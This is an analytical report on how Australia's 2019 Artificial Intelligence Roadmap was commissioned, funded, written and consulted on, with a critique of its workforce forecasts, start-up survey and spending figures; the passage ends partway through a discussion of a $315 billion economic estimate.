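# Australia's 2019 Artificial Intelligence Roadmap: how it was commissioned, written and researched

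## How the government commissioned the roadmap

In November 2019 the Australian Government released *Artificial Intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*, a 68-page roadmap for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia. The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the national science agency, prepared it through Data61, its data science and digital arm. Data61 worked with the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science ("the department"), which was in charge of federal industry and science policy. CSIRO and the department sat in the same ministerial portfolio, and parliament granted CSIRO's public funding to the department, which passed it on to the agency, according to the department's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018). By 2024 the department had become the Department of Industry,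 Science and Resources (iTnews, *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI*, 2024). CSIRO (2026) still filed a news release under Data61 in May 2026, but by November it had filed an article on digital outages, *Expert commentary* (2026), under a unit called Technology.

Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out three strategies a country can use to build its AI capability. Technological specialisation means picking a few fields and trying to gain an advantage in world markets. Mission directed research has clear targets on major national problems, and "business and knowledge ecosystems" draw on networks of expertise across jurisdictions. *Artificial Intelligence* proposes three areas in which Australia might specialise: health, ageing and disability; cities, towns and infrastructure; and natural resources and environment. It adds that specialising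 should not hold back AI research in other areas, since Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues expect many of the benefits to arise by chance. Seven foundations would support this work: a specialist AI workforce, help for workers who need to change careers, data governance and access, public trust, a stronger research pipeline, digital infrastructure with cybersecurity, and standards for safe and ethical AI. The paper also sketches a four-stage path to 2030, from prototypes to new export industries.

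### The 2018 Budget measure

The commission grew out of a recommendation. Innovation and Science Australia, the government's advisory board on innovation, had published a plan called *Australia 2030: Prosperity through Innovation*, in which it urged that a forthcoming digital economy strategy give priority to advanced capability in AI and machine learning (software that learns from data). In its reply of May 2018 the Australian Government (2018) supported the recommendation and pointed to that month's Budget, which committed $29.9 million over four years to gaps in the country's AI and machine learning capabilities. (All sums here are in Australian dollars unless a source leaves the currency open.)

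The government said the money would pay for PhD scholarships, online teaching resources for schools, a national AI ethics framework, and AI projects under the Cooperative Research Centres Program, which funds joint work by industry and researchers. It would also pay for a "Technology Roadmap by Data61", to inform government investment by identifying global opportunities in AI and machine learning and any barriers to their adoption in Australia.

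That item is the clearest public statement of what the government asked for. It contains no request for areas of specialisation or for an estimate of how many AI workers the country would need, though both became prominent parts of the finished roadmap. It is not publicly known whether Data61 and its partners added them during the work or the department asked for them later. The government did not explain why it chose Data61. In the same passage, it cited Data61's existing AI research on transport systems and the upkeep of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as evidence that work was already under way.

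In the Budget overview, *Stronger growth to create more jobs* (2018), the Australian Government promised a roadmap to support "planning future investment" and a standards framework separate from the ethics framework. Computerworld (2018) also reported all three documents. In its reply to the advisory board, however, the government had included standards in the ethics framework. The number of promised documents therefore varies between the government's texts, but all of them include the roadmap.

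The planned split of the $29.9 million is better documented. Information Age (2018) reported $26 million for the department, $2.3 million for CSIRO and $1.5 million for the Department of Education and Training. Those figures add up to $29.8 million, $0.1 million short of the total. The yearly amounts that the department published for itself and for CSIRO, and the education figures in ICT Career's *Budget brings STEM boost*, explain the difference. Australian budget years run from July to June.

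| $ million | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department | 5.125 | 9.946 | 7.277 | 3.736 | 26.084 |
| CSIRO | 1.272 | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.208 | 2.295 |
| Education and Training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| All three | 6.697 | 10.751 | 8.087 | 4.344 | 29.879 |

The total rounds to $29.9 million, so the reported split is right and the gap comes from rounding.

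In a footnote, the department assigned $25.0 million of this money, about 84 per cent, to the Cooperative Research Centres Program rather than the roadmap. The Australian Academy of Science's *Good outcomes for science in Budget 2018* (2018) describes the measure as a $25 million research initiative, which matches the research centres' share and leaves out the rest. The remaining $4.9 million or so had to pay for everything else the government had promised, from the scholarships to the ethics framework.

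### What the roadmap itself cost

The budget documents give no separate figure for the roadmap, but they allow a rough upper limit to be worked out. After the $25.0 million for the research centres, the department had about $1.1 million left over four years, including nearly $0.6 million for its own running costs. CSIRO had $2.3 million. If the education money was spent on education and the roadmap was funded from this measure alone, it cost at most about $3.4 million.

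The true figure from this source was probably well below that, because the same $3.4 million also had to cover the ethics framework and any work on the standards framework. CSIRO's share also ran until June 2022, more than two years after the roadmap came out. More than half of that share, $1.27 million, fell in 2018–19, when Data61 called for public input and finished the ethics paper. That timing suggests the money paid for the joint project, but the department did not say what CSIRO's share was for, and it could equally have included some of the scholarships.

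The ceiling also doesn't hold if Data61 used other funds. CSIRO expected total resources of about $1.65 billion in 2018–19, and a few researchers' salaries would not be noticeable in a total that large. Hajkowicz and colleagues write only that the Australian Government funded the study, without naming an amount or a Budget measure. A contract notice might answer part of the question, particularly for AlphaBeta, the economics consultancy that supplied five of the twelve authors, but it is unconfirmed whether the department or CSIRO published one.

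### One project, two documents

Data61 set out to write the roadmap and the ethics framework together. In September 2018, four months after the Budget, it invited the public, in *A roadmap for artificial intelligence*, to comment on a single project, the "Artificial Intelligence Roadmap and Ethics Framework". Data61's Strategic Insight team led the work in partnership with the department and the Office of the Queensland Chief Entrepreneur, a state government body. People could fill in an online survey or talk to the team at a booth at Data61's conference, D61+ Live. Natalie Rens, who was later listed as an author of the roadmap for the Queensland office, also asked AI start-ups to complete a short survey and told them the team was working "to develop an Australian AI policy".

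The ethics half came out first, in April 2019, when the government published *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* ("the ethics paper"), a discussion paper that Data61 had prepared. The roadmap followed seven months later, a year and a half after the Budget. By then Scott Morrison, who had delivered the 2018 Budget as treasurer, was prime minister, and Karen Andrews had been the minister responsible for industry, science and technology since August 2018.

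Andrews released the roadmap at Techtonic, a national AI summit at Old Parliament House in Canberra, on Friday 15 November 2019. The minister's website lists the speech, Andrews (2019), *Opening keynote at Techtonic*, under that date. The Committee for Melbourne's *A Federal Government Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an independent account, records that the Committee's representatives attended the summit that day. The Australian Government's press release, *AI the next frontier to solving national challenges*, places the roadmap's release and the summit on the same day. The later dates in circulation come from CSIRO's news release of Monday 18 November and its further post of 26 November.

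By the time of the summit, the government was also further along with the ethics half of the project than with the roadmap. In *Opening keynote at Techtonic*, Andrews told the audience that the government had launched its AI Ethics Framework the week before. The framework set out eight principles, including fairness, privacy protection and accountability, for organisations that develop or adopt AI. The government had therefore moved from a discussion paper on ethics to its own principles, but it had only just published the roadmap's advice, and the minister looked forward to hearing responses to it at the summit that afternoon.

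### Advice to the government

CSIRO has described the government's part in the roadmap in different ways. On its web page for the roadmap, CSIRO credits the Australian Government with publishing it and says Data61 and the department "codeveloped" it. CSIRO's post of 26 November, *Australia’s AI roadmap launched* (2019), gives the same account. Neither mentions the Queensland office, which was a partner in the project in 2018. In its news release, CSIRO (2019) described the roadmap as "developed for the Australian Government", which makes the government sound more like a client than a co-author.

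The roadmap's own wording is more careful. In the foreword, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, describes the ethics paper as "co-developed" but says that CSIRO "worked with" the department on the roadmap. In the executive summary, Hajkowicz and colleagues write that Data61 prepared the document "to inform the Australian Government's consideration of potential directions" for the uptake of AI. In the speech, Andrews presented "the Government's AI Roadmap", then explained in the next sentence that Data61 had developed it and that it "informs the Government's approach".

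These descriptions can all be true if the government paid for the roadmap and published it, the department helped to shape it, and Data61 and its partners wrote it. The details of the document fit this reading. CSIRO holds the copyright, whereas the Commonwealth of Australia holds it for the Budget papers. None of the twelve authors lists the department as an employer. The authors thank "the many Australian Government staff who provided detailed comments and guidance", and the steering committee that guided the research included government members. "Co-developed" therefore seems fair if it means that officials had a say before publication, but too strong if it means that the department wrote part of the text. It is unknown what the officials changed.

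The roadmap was advice and did not commit the government to any spending. It asks government, industry and the community to "consider taking action" on the seven foundations, and its chapter on the three areas is headed "Possible AI Specialisations for Australia". The executive summary gives no budget or responsible agency for any of these proposals, and Andrews announced no new money for them in the speech or the press release. The roadmap therefore fell short of the "Australian AI policy" that Rens had mentioned to start-ups in 2018.

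Riley's *AI roadmap points to co-creation* reported that Clare O'Neil, the Labor opposition's innovation spokesperson, complained at the launch that the government had committed only $29.9 million over four years. O'Neil compared this with $2.4 billion over five years in France, $2.7 billion in South Korea and more than $30 billion that China was seeking to invest. The comparison is loose because it sets a single Australian Budget measure against whole national programs and, in China's case, against money the country was still seeking to invest. But O'Neil was right about the size of Australia's commitment, which in November 2019 was still the sum from May 2018. The roadmap had added nothing to it.

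CSIRO had AI funding of its own, a $19 million research program on AI and machine learning that it announced in November 2018, a year before the roadmap appeared. Riley described the program as an investment in the roadmap's three areas, but it only partly matched them. CSIRO gave the program's targets as food security and quality, health and wellbeing, sustainable energy and resources, resilient environments, and Australian and regional security. The list does not include cities or infrastructure. The program also did not follow from the roadmap, because CSIRO announced it while the roadmap project was still under way.

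The $19 million also matters because CSIRO was advising the government on where to invest in AI while running AI research that such investment might support. The roadmap presents some of CSIRO's own projects, including the sensors on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, as examples of what Australia does well. This overlap is hard to avoid when a government asks its national science agency for advice, and it does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to check who else contributed to the text.

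## Who wrote it and who was consulted

Half of the roadmap's twelve authors worked outside CSIRO. Hajkowicz and colleagues list themselves by surname and initials, with one institution each:

| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Data61 | S. A. Hajkowicz, S. Karimi, T. Wark, C. Chen, M. Evans, D. Dawson |
| AlphaBeta | A. Charlton, T. Brennan, C. Moffatt, S. Srikumar, K. J. Tong |
| Office of the Queensland Chief Entrepreneur | N. Rens |

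Natalie Rens, the only author from a government office, worked for a state government rather than the federal government. None of the twelve authors lists CSIRO Futures, CSIRO's separate advisory unit, as an affiliation.

The list does not show who did which part. Hajkowicz and colleagues write "we" for every piece of analysis and include no statement of contributions. The text gives no grounds for crediting the workforce forecast to AlphaBeta, although forecasting is ordinary work for an economics consultancy. Rens's part is a little clearer because of the September 2018 call for AI start-ups to complete a survey, but it is unknown who analysed the answers.

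The Australian Government's press release and CSIRO's *AI for health infrastructure and natural resources key to Australia's future prosperity* (2019) credit Data61 but don't mention the consultancy AlphaBeta. Riley reported that Data61 had written the roadmap "in conjunction with advisory firm AlphaBeta", which fits the author list better. The roadmap also cites earlier AlphaBeta reports for some of its economic figures, so for those figures part of the team was relying on its own firm's work.

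### The lead author and the Strategic Insight team

CSIRO named Stefan Hajkowicz as the lead author. He was a senior principal scientist at Data61 in strategic foresight, in which researchers explore plausible futures to help organisations make decisions. According to Creative Innovation's *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz* (2019), a speaker's biography for a conference that April, he had a doctorate in geography and postgraduate qualifications in economics, and had done research in decision theory, including methods for choosing between options when there are several objectives.

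That background suits a paper about where a country should concentrate its effort. But the biography mentions no research on AI itself, so much of the technical knowledge presumably came from co-authors and reviewers. The roadmap contains no biographies, so it is hard to say how much came from the co-authors.

Hajkowicz also led the unit behind the project, Data61's Strategic Insight team. Creative Innovation describes it as a group of "researchers and consultants" who help organisations deal with digital disruption. By 2019 other sources called it the Insight Team, including Group of Eight's *Go8 Summit* (2019), the programme for an AI meeting run by an association of research universities. The programme lists a keynote by Hajkowicz on the ethics framework on 31 October, two weeks before the roadmap came out.

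The roadmap and the ethics paper had the same leader but mostly different writers. Only Hajkowicz and Dawson are credited on both. The ethics paper has eight authors, with Dawson and E. Schleiger listed as joint first authors, and none of the eight is from AlphaBeta or the Queensland office.

### The steering committee

Hajkowicz and colleagues thank a steering committee that "guided the research", but they do not give its size or name its chair or members. The names are also missing from the ethics paper's acknowledgements and from CSIRO's web pages for the two documents, so readers cannot check whether a company or agency that stood to gain from a particular area of specialisation was on the committee.

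The committee's make-up is uncertain. The Artificial Intelligence Roadmap describes the members as experts from industry, government and community organisations, whereas an Australian Government press release described them as coming from industry, academia and government. The press release may be loosely worded, but the difference affects who had a say, since a patients' group or a charity would count as a community organisation and a university normally would not.

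The ethics paper thanks its steering committee in exactly the same sentence. There was probably one committee for one joint project, although the writers might have reused the sentence for two different groups.

### One round of workshops or two

The same question matters more for the workshops. In the roadmap, Hajkowicz and colleagues thank "hundreds of individuals" for attending workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. They had already thanked people in the ethics paper for attending consultative workshops in the same four cities, listed in the same order. CSIRO's web page for the ethics framework dates those workshops to 2018, so strictly the date applies only to the ethics half of the project. There is no separate date for any workshops on the roadmap.

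One round of workshops probably served both documents. Data61 was running the two as a single project in 2018, so touring the same cities twice would have been an odd use of a small budget. The acknowledgements in the later paper also add the Sydney conference of October 2019 to the Brisbane one of the year before, and further workshops would probably have been listed there too.

The case is not conclusive. The word "hundreds" is new in the roadmap and could reflect extra events in 2019 or just a more generous acknowledgement of the earlier ones. Attendance lists or agendas would settle the matter, but neither is publicly available. There is also no breakdown of the hundreds by city or occupation.

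If there was only one round of workshops, the participants gave their views at least ten months before the roadmap appeared. Material was still being added long after that, as the roadmap includes share-market data up to July 2019 and cites a web page accessed on 10 September 2019. Participants may have helped to set the direction of the work, but they could not have commented on the finished text. They would also have had to divide their time between ethics and industry strategy, and it is unknown how much of any session was about the roadmap.

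### The D61+ LIVE conferences

The authors also thank people who attended D61+ LIVE in Brisbane and Sydney, which was a technology showcase, not a policy consultation. In *D61+ Live* (2018), CSIRO's Data61 invited visitors to the Brisbane event to try its technology and hear speakers on technological trends. *Adrian's talk at D61+ Live* (Turner, 2018) gives the dates as 18 and 19 September 2018.

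The Brisbane event included a talk on teaching robots to deceive people and a workshop on how Data61 designs its prototypes, according to Inspiring NSW's *D61+ LIVE* (2018). It also had a booth where visitors could discuss the roadmap and ethics project with the team, and Data61 opened an online survey for the occasion. It is unknown how many people visited the booth or filled in the survey. The roadmap contains results from a survey of start-ups but none from the general public.

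The Sydney conference came very late, about six weeks before the minister released the roadmap. Inspiring NSW's *D61+ LIVE 2019* (2019) gave the dates as 2 and 3 October 2019 and the venue as Carriageworks. CSIRO's *Australia's science, tech and innovation showcase event returns exploring Intelligence Amplified* advertised displays of more than 40 of the agency's projects and masterclasses on subjects such as building ethical AI systems. Comments made at the conference could still have changed a sentence or an example, but little time remained for new analysis. Attendance at either event is a poor measure of consultation, so visitors to the showcases should not be added to the hundreds of people at the workshops.

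### Who saw the drafts

Two groups definitely commented on the work in detail. One was government staff, whom the roadmap thanks for their comments. The ethics paper's acknowledgements don't thank any, so officials seem to have been more closely involved in the roadmap, or at least its authors were more open about it. Officials were also among the people the advice was for, so their comments are better evidence that the roadmap was useful to the government than that it was right.

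The other group was the peer reviewers. Hajkowicz and colleagues name eight people who gave input on "early drafts":

- Andrew Reeson, Olivier Salvado, Elliot Duff and Sue Keay, all of Data61
- Toby Walsh, of Data61 and the University of New South Wales
- Michael Milford and Peter Corke, of Queensland University of Technology (QUT)
- Lauren Palmer, of the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which four national academies give joint policy advice

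Five of the eight therefore had a Data61 affiliation, as did half of the authors. Hajkowicz and colleagues name four reviewers for the ethics paper, of whom only Walsh was affiliated with Data61. The others came from universities and a hospital.

Keay also had a recent connection with QUT. CSIRO's *Dr Sue Keay to lead Data61's Cyber Physical Systems research program* (2018) says she was due to join Data61 in January 2019 after serving as chief operating officer of the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, which had its headquarters at QUT. It also says she had led the development of Australia's first robotics roadmap. QUT's work features prominently in the AI roadmap, which describes the university's weeding machine, AgBot II, as one of the world's leading agricultural robots and gives its starfish-hunting COTSbot as an example of AI that protects the Great Barrier Reef.

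Every reviewer except Palmer came from CSIRO or QUT. People so close to the work were well placed to catch technical mistakes, but less well placed to judge whether the roadmap gave too much room to the two institutions' projects or whether different areas would have served the country better. The reviewers' comments are not public, and because they read early drafts, it is unclear whether they saw the workforce forecast or the three areas in their final form.

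### What the consultation can support

Larry Marshall writes in the foreword that the roadmap incorporates "feedback gathered through national consultation with government, academic and industry stakeholders". The Australian Government went further, calling the roadmap "the outcome of extensive consultation workshops across the country", with guidance from the steering committee. The acknowledgements are good evidence that the workshops took place and that many people attended, but they are not evidence that the roadmap's content came from those people.

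Hajkowicz and colleagues do not trace any finding in the roadmap to a workshop participant. In the chapters, they support their points with published studies, job advertisements, case studies and the survey of start-ups. They do not report what anyone said at a workshop, which suggestions they rejected or where participants disagreed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether farmers and nurses welcomed the three areas of specialisation, asked for others or never heard of them.

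Marshall's remarks at the launch come closest to linking the consultation with the choice of areas. Riley reported that Marshall saw the process, including "lengthy consultations with industry, academia and government", as a good opportunity to narrow the country's focus. But Marshall then explained the choice "from our perspective", as a search for uses of AI that suited Australia's natural advantages. This sounds more like CSIRO's own judgement than a summary of what stakeholders asked for, though a comment to a reporter is weak evidence of how a team of twelve made its decisions.

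### A public draft for the ethics paper only

The process for the ethics paper was more open, because the department invited written submissions until 31 May 2019. Hajkowicz and colleagues opened the paper with seven questions for readers, including whether the proposed principles were the right ones and whether they reflected the Australian public's values. The department promised to publish the responses unless the sender asked for confidentiality.

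Outsiders can therefore see what at least some respondents wanted. ACOLA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019), for example, called the paper's eight principles a strong framework but proposed five further actions, including public education about AI and guidelines for organisations that buy it. ACOLA also argued for "meaningful consultation with civil society, industry, academia and government". Readers can compare these requests with the principles the government later adopted. Submissions are biased towards organisations with staff and time, which are the most likely to write them, but readers can see this bias.

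There is no sign that the roadmap had a public draft. CSIRO's web page for it, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2019), offers only the final report, and Hajkowicz and colleagues mention public consultation only in connection with the ethics framework. The public could give its views on the roadmap in September 2018, before the team had published anything to respond to, and again once it was final. The reason the roadmap and the ethics framework were handled differently is not publicly known. The government may have thought that principles it planned to adopt needed more public scrutiny than advice it could ignore, though both documents were meant to inform its approach.

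A third publicly funded study from the same year shows that more disclosure was possible. *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019), a report for ACOLA published in July, names all seven members of the expert working group that wrote it and includes sections on written submissions, peer review and how the group gathered evidence. Walsh co-chaired the group and Palmer helped to manage the project, so two of the roadmap's eight reviewers had just worked on a report that documented its sources of advice far more fully.

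## What the authors counted and surveyed themselves

For the roadmap, Hajkowicz and colleagues analysed job advertisements, surveyed AI start-ups, counted uses of AI in Australia, added up research grants and reviewed other countries' AI programs. They published a headline result for each, but only the grant total comes with enough detail for others to reproduce it.

### The workforce forecast

The team began its forecast with more than 4 million Australian job advertisements since 2014 and classed 5,200 of them, or about 0.13 per cent, as closely related to AI. After comparing these with other datasets, Hajkowicz and colleagues estimated that Australia had 6,600 AI specialist workers, up from 650 in 2014. They forecast that industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 such workers by 2030. The category covers data science as well as more specialised fields such as robotics, computer vision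 and language technology.

Advertisements alone could not have produced the figure of 6,600. An advertisement shows only that an employer wanted to hire someone. A workforce estimate also has to count people already in the job and people who started without answering an advertisement, such as a founder who builds a start-up's AI, and subtract people who leave. Even if each of the 5,200 advertisements had added one worker to the original 650 and nobody had left, the total would be only 5,850. The other datasets, or some kind of scaling, must have made up the difference. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not name those datasets or explain how they decided which advertisements were closely related to AI.

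If the 6,600 is a figure for 2019, the estimates imply these growth rates:

| Period | Start | End | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | 650 | 6,600 | 59% |
| 2019 to 2030, bottom of the range | 6,600 | 32,000 | 15% |
| 2019 to 2030, top of the range | 6,600 | 161,000 | 34% |

Both ends of the range therefore assume that growth would slow a great deal. Some slowing was sensible to assume, because at 59 per cent a year Australia would have had about 1.1 million AI specialists by 2030, well above the 663,100 people whom the roadmap counts in the country's entire information and communications technology (ICT) workforce. But the result depends heavily on how much growth slows, and Hajkowicz and colleagues did not publish their assumptions for either end. They say only that the range is wide because nobody knows how far the science will advance or how widely industry will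 adopt AI. They give no central estimate and do not say whether one end is more likely than the other.

The top of the range nevertheless got most of the attention, starting in the roadmap itself. Its opening page of "quick facts" says that industry needs "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers" and leaves out the 32,000. Information Age began its report on the launch with the same figure, though it gave the full range further down. The roadmap's use of "new" is also doubtful, because its workforce chapter presents the range as the total workforce in 2030. On that reading, industry would need about 25,000 to 154,000 extra workers.

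The roadmap's figures on location probably come from the same advertisements. Hajkowicz and colleagues estimate that the share of AI jobs in Sydney and Melbourne fell from 89 per cent in 2015 to 75 per cent in 2018, and they report strong growth in some regional areas, including Ballarat and outback South Australia. The shift between the big cities is plausible, but the regional claim is much weaker. Spreading 5,200 advertisements over about five years and the whole country would leave very few for a place like outback South Australia, where a handful of extra jobs could look like strong growth.

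### How much the definition matters

On the same page as their count of 6,600 AI specialists, Hajkowicz and colleagues cite an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that Australia had about 301,000 data scientists in 2017. They define AI specialists to include people employed in data science, yet Deloitte's figure is 45 times their total and nearly twice the top of their range for 2030. Deloitte must have counted a much wider group, but the roadmap does not explain the difference.

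The roadmap uses the Deloitte figure to support its claim that supply was already failing to meet demand. Deloitte expected the number of data scientists to grow by 2.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent for all jobs. That suggests a healthy occupation but is poor evidence of a shortage. It is also far below the 59 per cent a year implied by the roadmap's own estimates.

The third and largest figure is for retraining. Hajkowicz and colleagues write that their analysis found about 500,000 ICT workers, three-quarters of the ICT workforce, with the right foundational skills and aptitudes to specialise in AI. About 470,000 of them were simply people in the ten occupations the team considered most relevant to AI, including computer networking and web development. Occupation is a rough guide to skills and a poor one to aptitude, so the 500,000 is better read as the number of people who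 might be worth retraining than as the number who could do the work.

Later figures have the same problem. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, forecast up to 200,000 AI jobs by 2030 in *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024). It also estimated that the AI workforce had grown from around 800 in 2014 to more than 33,000 in 2023. Taken at face value, this means Australia passed the bottom of the roadmap's 2030 range seven years early. Steady growth towards that range would have produced a workforce of between about 11,700 and 21,100 by 2023, well below the Tech Council's estimate.

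The two groups counted different sets of workers, however. The Tech Council included non-technical jobs directly related to building and scaling AI systems. InnovationAus reported that these covered sales and human resources staff at AI companies, as well as people who manage or regulate AI. Microsoft, LinkedIn and Workday, which sponsored the study, also had a commercial interest in AI skills. The two estimates for 2014 were still close, at 650 and 800, so the wider definition made little difference then. It could have mattered more by 2023, once AI companies had grown large enough to need sales teams. The comparison suggests that the bottom of the roadmap's range was too low, but confirming this would require a count of technical staff alone.

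More recent figures measure other things. *Australia's tech workforce nears 1 million amid AI* (Tarre, 2026) used Tech Council data to report that Australia had about 977,000 tech workers of all kinds by November 2025. The roadmap's lower and upper figures would be about 3 and 16 per cent of that workforce. *Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025) again used job advertisements, and found that 0.9 per cent of those posted in 2024 asked for technical AI-related skills, up from 0.2 per cent in 2015. Demand had clearly grown, but a share of postings cannot be converted into a number of workers without information missing from the roadmap.

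The 2025 study also shows how much such counts depend on the method. Its 0.2 per cent for 2015 is higher than the roadmap's 0.13 per cent for the whole period since 2014, even though demand for AI workers was rising throughout. The later team, which also included Hajkowicz, must have used a broader rule or a different set of advertisements. Bratanova and colleagues listed their AI search terms in an appendix, and a similar list in the roadmap would have answered one of the main questions about the 6,600.

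### The survey of start-ups

Hajkowicz and colleagues surveyed 72 AI start-ups, and 84 per cent said they were adapting or developing novel algorithms rather than simply using AI toolboxes. The answers probably came from the short online questionnaire that Natalie Rens promoted in September 2018, though the roadmap does not give the survey's dates or questions.

Seventy-two start-ups is a respectable number of respondents. Judging by Startup Muster, a survey of Australian start-ups, the country had roughly 300 AI start-ups in 2018, so 72 would be about a quarter of them. If the team had picked the 72 at random, the true share would probably lie within seven or eight percentage points of 84 per cent.

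The start-ups that responded were self-selected. Rens appealed for responses on Twitter, telling founders that their answers would help the team decide how best to support AI start-ups, and Data61 reproduced the appeal on its website. Founders who followed Rens or Data61 were more likely to see it, and those who hoped for government support had more reason to reply. They also had a reason to describe their technology as original. Nobody appears to have checked the answers against the companies' products.

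The phrase "adapting or developing" is also broad. It groups companies that adjust someone else's published algorithm with those that invent their own, and most firms that do serious work with machine learning could claim the former. The figure of 84 per cent doesn't quite fit 72 responses, because 60 out of 72 is 83.3 per cent and 61 is 84.7 per cent, which round to 83 and 85. Either some start-ups skipped the question or the team rounded 84.7 down.

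The survey supports only the claim that several dozen Australian start-ups described themselves as doing technical work on algorithms in about 2018. It can't show what share of all AI start-ups did so, or how good the work was, though Information Age called the result "a key measure of innovation".

The survey may be more useful for the problems that start-ups reported, because founders know their own difficulties better than an outside researcher does. These problems included finding skilled staff, raising money, gaining access to markets and industry's aversion to risk. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not say how many respondents named each problem, so readers cannot tell whether five companies reported it or 50.

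### How fast AI start-ups were growing

For data on the wider start-up scene, the team relied on Startup Muster. The roadmap states twice that 21 per cent of Australia's 1,465 start-ups considered AI relevant to their products or services in 2018, but it describes the change from 2017 inconsistently. The quick facts say the share had "increased 6% from 2017", while the chapter on Australia says it had "increased from 6% in 2017", which would mean it more than tripled in a year.

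The quick facts are nearly right. Startup Daily's *Number of early-stage startups active in Australia down from 2017* (2018) gives the share as 14.5 per cent in 2017 and 20.6 per cent in 2018. The chapter's 6 per cent could be a garbled version of that rise of about six percentage points, or it could be the figure for the wrong year, since Startup Daily's *Startup Muster 2017 finds almost 36 percent of founders were born outside* (2017) gives the share for 2016 as 6.4 per cent.

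Even the correct comparison overstates the growth in the number of AI start-ups, because the estimated total number of start-ups fell from 1,675 to 1,465 over the same year. Applying the shares to those totals gives about 243 AI start-ups in 2017 and 302 in 2018, an increase of about a quarter. These numbers are rough, because the percentages describe the people who answered the survey and the totals are estimates that Startup Muster made with help from Data61. However, Cotton (2018), in *Is the honeymoon over?*, reported that Startup Muster reviewed submissions by hand and removed many businesses that called themselves start-ups but did not meet its definition.

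### The count of AI applications

The team also identified 285 applications of AI in Australia, 152 of them by companies, 93 by governments and 40 by research organisations. The roadmap does not list them or break them down by industry, although an industry breakdown would have helped readers judge which fields Australia was strong in. It is unknown where the team looked, when it stopped or whether it counted a trial the same as a system in daily use.

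Hajkowicz and colleagues cite the count as part of their evidence for "widespread development and application" of AI across the country. They found examples in all three kinds of organisation, but a list of examples cannot show what proportion of companies or agencies used AI. The list was also almost certainly incomplete. Companies account for 152 of the applications, while Startup Muster's figures imply about twice as many AI start-ups, not counting banks, mining companies or other established firms.

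Governments make up a third of the total. They may have been keen users of AI, or the share may only reflect that public agencies announce their projects while companies often keep theirs quiet. A team from a government agency would also have heard about government projects more easily.

### Research grants

The grant figure is the easiest to check. Hajkowicz and colleagues took it from the public database of the Australian Research Council, which funds university research, by adding up projects under field code 801, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". The total since 2010 was $243 million, in dollars not adjusted for inflation:

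| Year | $ million |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 |
| 2011 | 26 |
| 2012 | 22 |
| 2013 | 31 |
| 2014 | 47 |
| 2015 | 18 |
| 2016 | 19 |
| 2017 | 25 |
| 2018 | 28 |
| 2019 | 18 |

The 2014 peak includes a single $19 million project on robotic vision at Queensland University of Technology. The team seems to have assigned the whole grant to that year, so the table shows when the council awarded money rather than when researchers spent it.

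The council's awards fell from $135 million in the first five years to $108 million in the next five. Without the robotic vision project, the first figure is $116 million, still higher than the second, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. The 2019 figure may be incomplete, as the team collected the data that year. Even so, there is no sign of the growth one might expect in a field that other governments were rushing to fund. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not comment on the lack of growth, though it would have strengthened their case for a bigger research pipeline.

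The field code includes image processing that some people would not call AI, and it excludes AI research filed under another field, such as medicine or engineering. The total also leaves out money from other funders, including CSIRO's own budget. It is a sound measure of one council's support for one category of research, but without equivalent figures for other countries it is little help in judging whether Australia was ahead or behind.

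### What other countries were spending

Hajkowicz and colleagues write that 14 of the world's most advanced economies had announced $86 billion in AI programs and activities "in the past few years". Most of this money was public, but some was private. The figure was at least seven months old when the roadmap was published, because it had already appeared in the April 2019 ethics paper. In that paper, Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues credit the figure to "Data61 analysis" and describe the 14 economies as "14 countries and international organisations".

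The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because an international organisation is not an economy, unless the team meant the European Union. The roadmap's review of AI activity abroad discusses the United States, China, the European Commission, Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and France, then names eight more places. That makes 15, or 14 without the Commission. If the $86 billion figure was based on these places, the roadmap's description would fit only if the team left the Commission out.

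The difference could affect the total because European Union members pay into the budget that the Commission spends, so a tally that included the Commission alongside Germany and France might count some money twice. The roadmap has no table of amounts by country, and the review gives no spending figure for any of the places it covers. It is also unclear how the team converted currencies or handled programs of different lengths. The $86 billion figure shows that governments were announcing very large sums, but it isn't reliable enough to compare their yearly spending with Australia's.

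The country descriptions have no citations, and at least one is wrong. Hajkowicz and colleagues present *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* as the United Kingdom's AI strategy, but it was a House of Lords select committee report, published in April 2018. The committee made recommendations to the government but couldn't commit it to any policy or spending. The mistake would affect the $86 billion only if the team had also counted the committee's proposals as announced funding, which outsiders can't check without a figure for the United Kingdom.

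## Published studies and the choice of three areas

Hajkowicz and colleagues relied on estimates of AI's economic value that consultancies had already published. Their page of quick facts lists digital technologies, including AI, as "potentially worth" $315 billion to Australia by 2028, and AI as potentially worth $22.17 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Larry Marshall puts the global figure at $13 trillion in the foreword.

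### The $315 billion for Australia

The Australian figure comes from *Digital Innovation* (2018), a report that Data61 commissioned from AlphaBeta, the roadmap's other main authoring organisation. The report's last chapter explains how Data61 could help Australia gain this money, so the agency had some interest in a large figure.

AlphaBeta estimated that between 2000 and 2018 digital innovation contributed 7.4 per cent of GDP in Australia and 11.2 per cent in advanced economies generally. The estimate combined investment in digital equipment and software, better business processes, new digital industries and digital exports. AlphaBeta then assumed that Australia would gradually close the gap by 2028, and added up the extra GDP over the ten years. It discounted future gains by 10 per cent a year, because money is worth less the later it is received.

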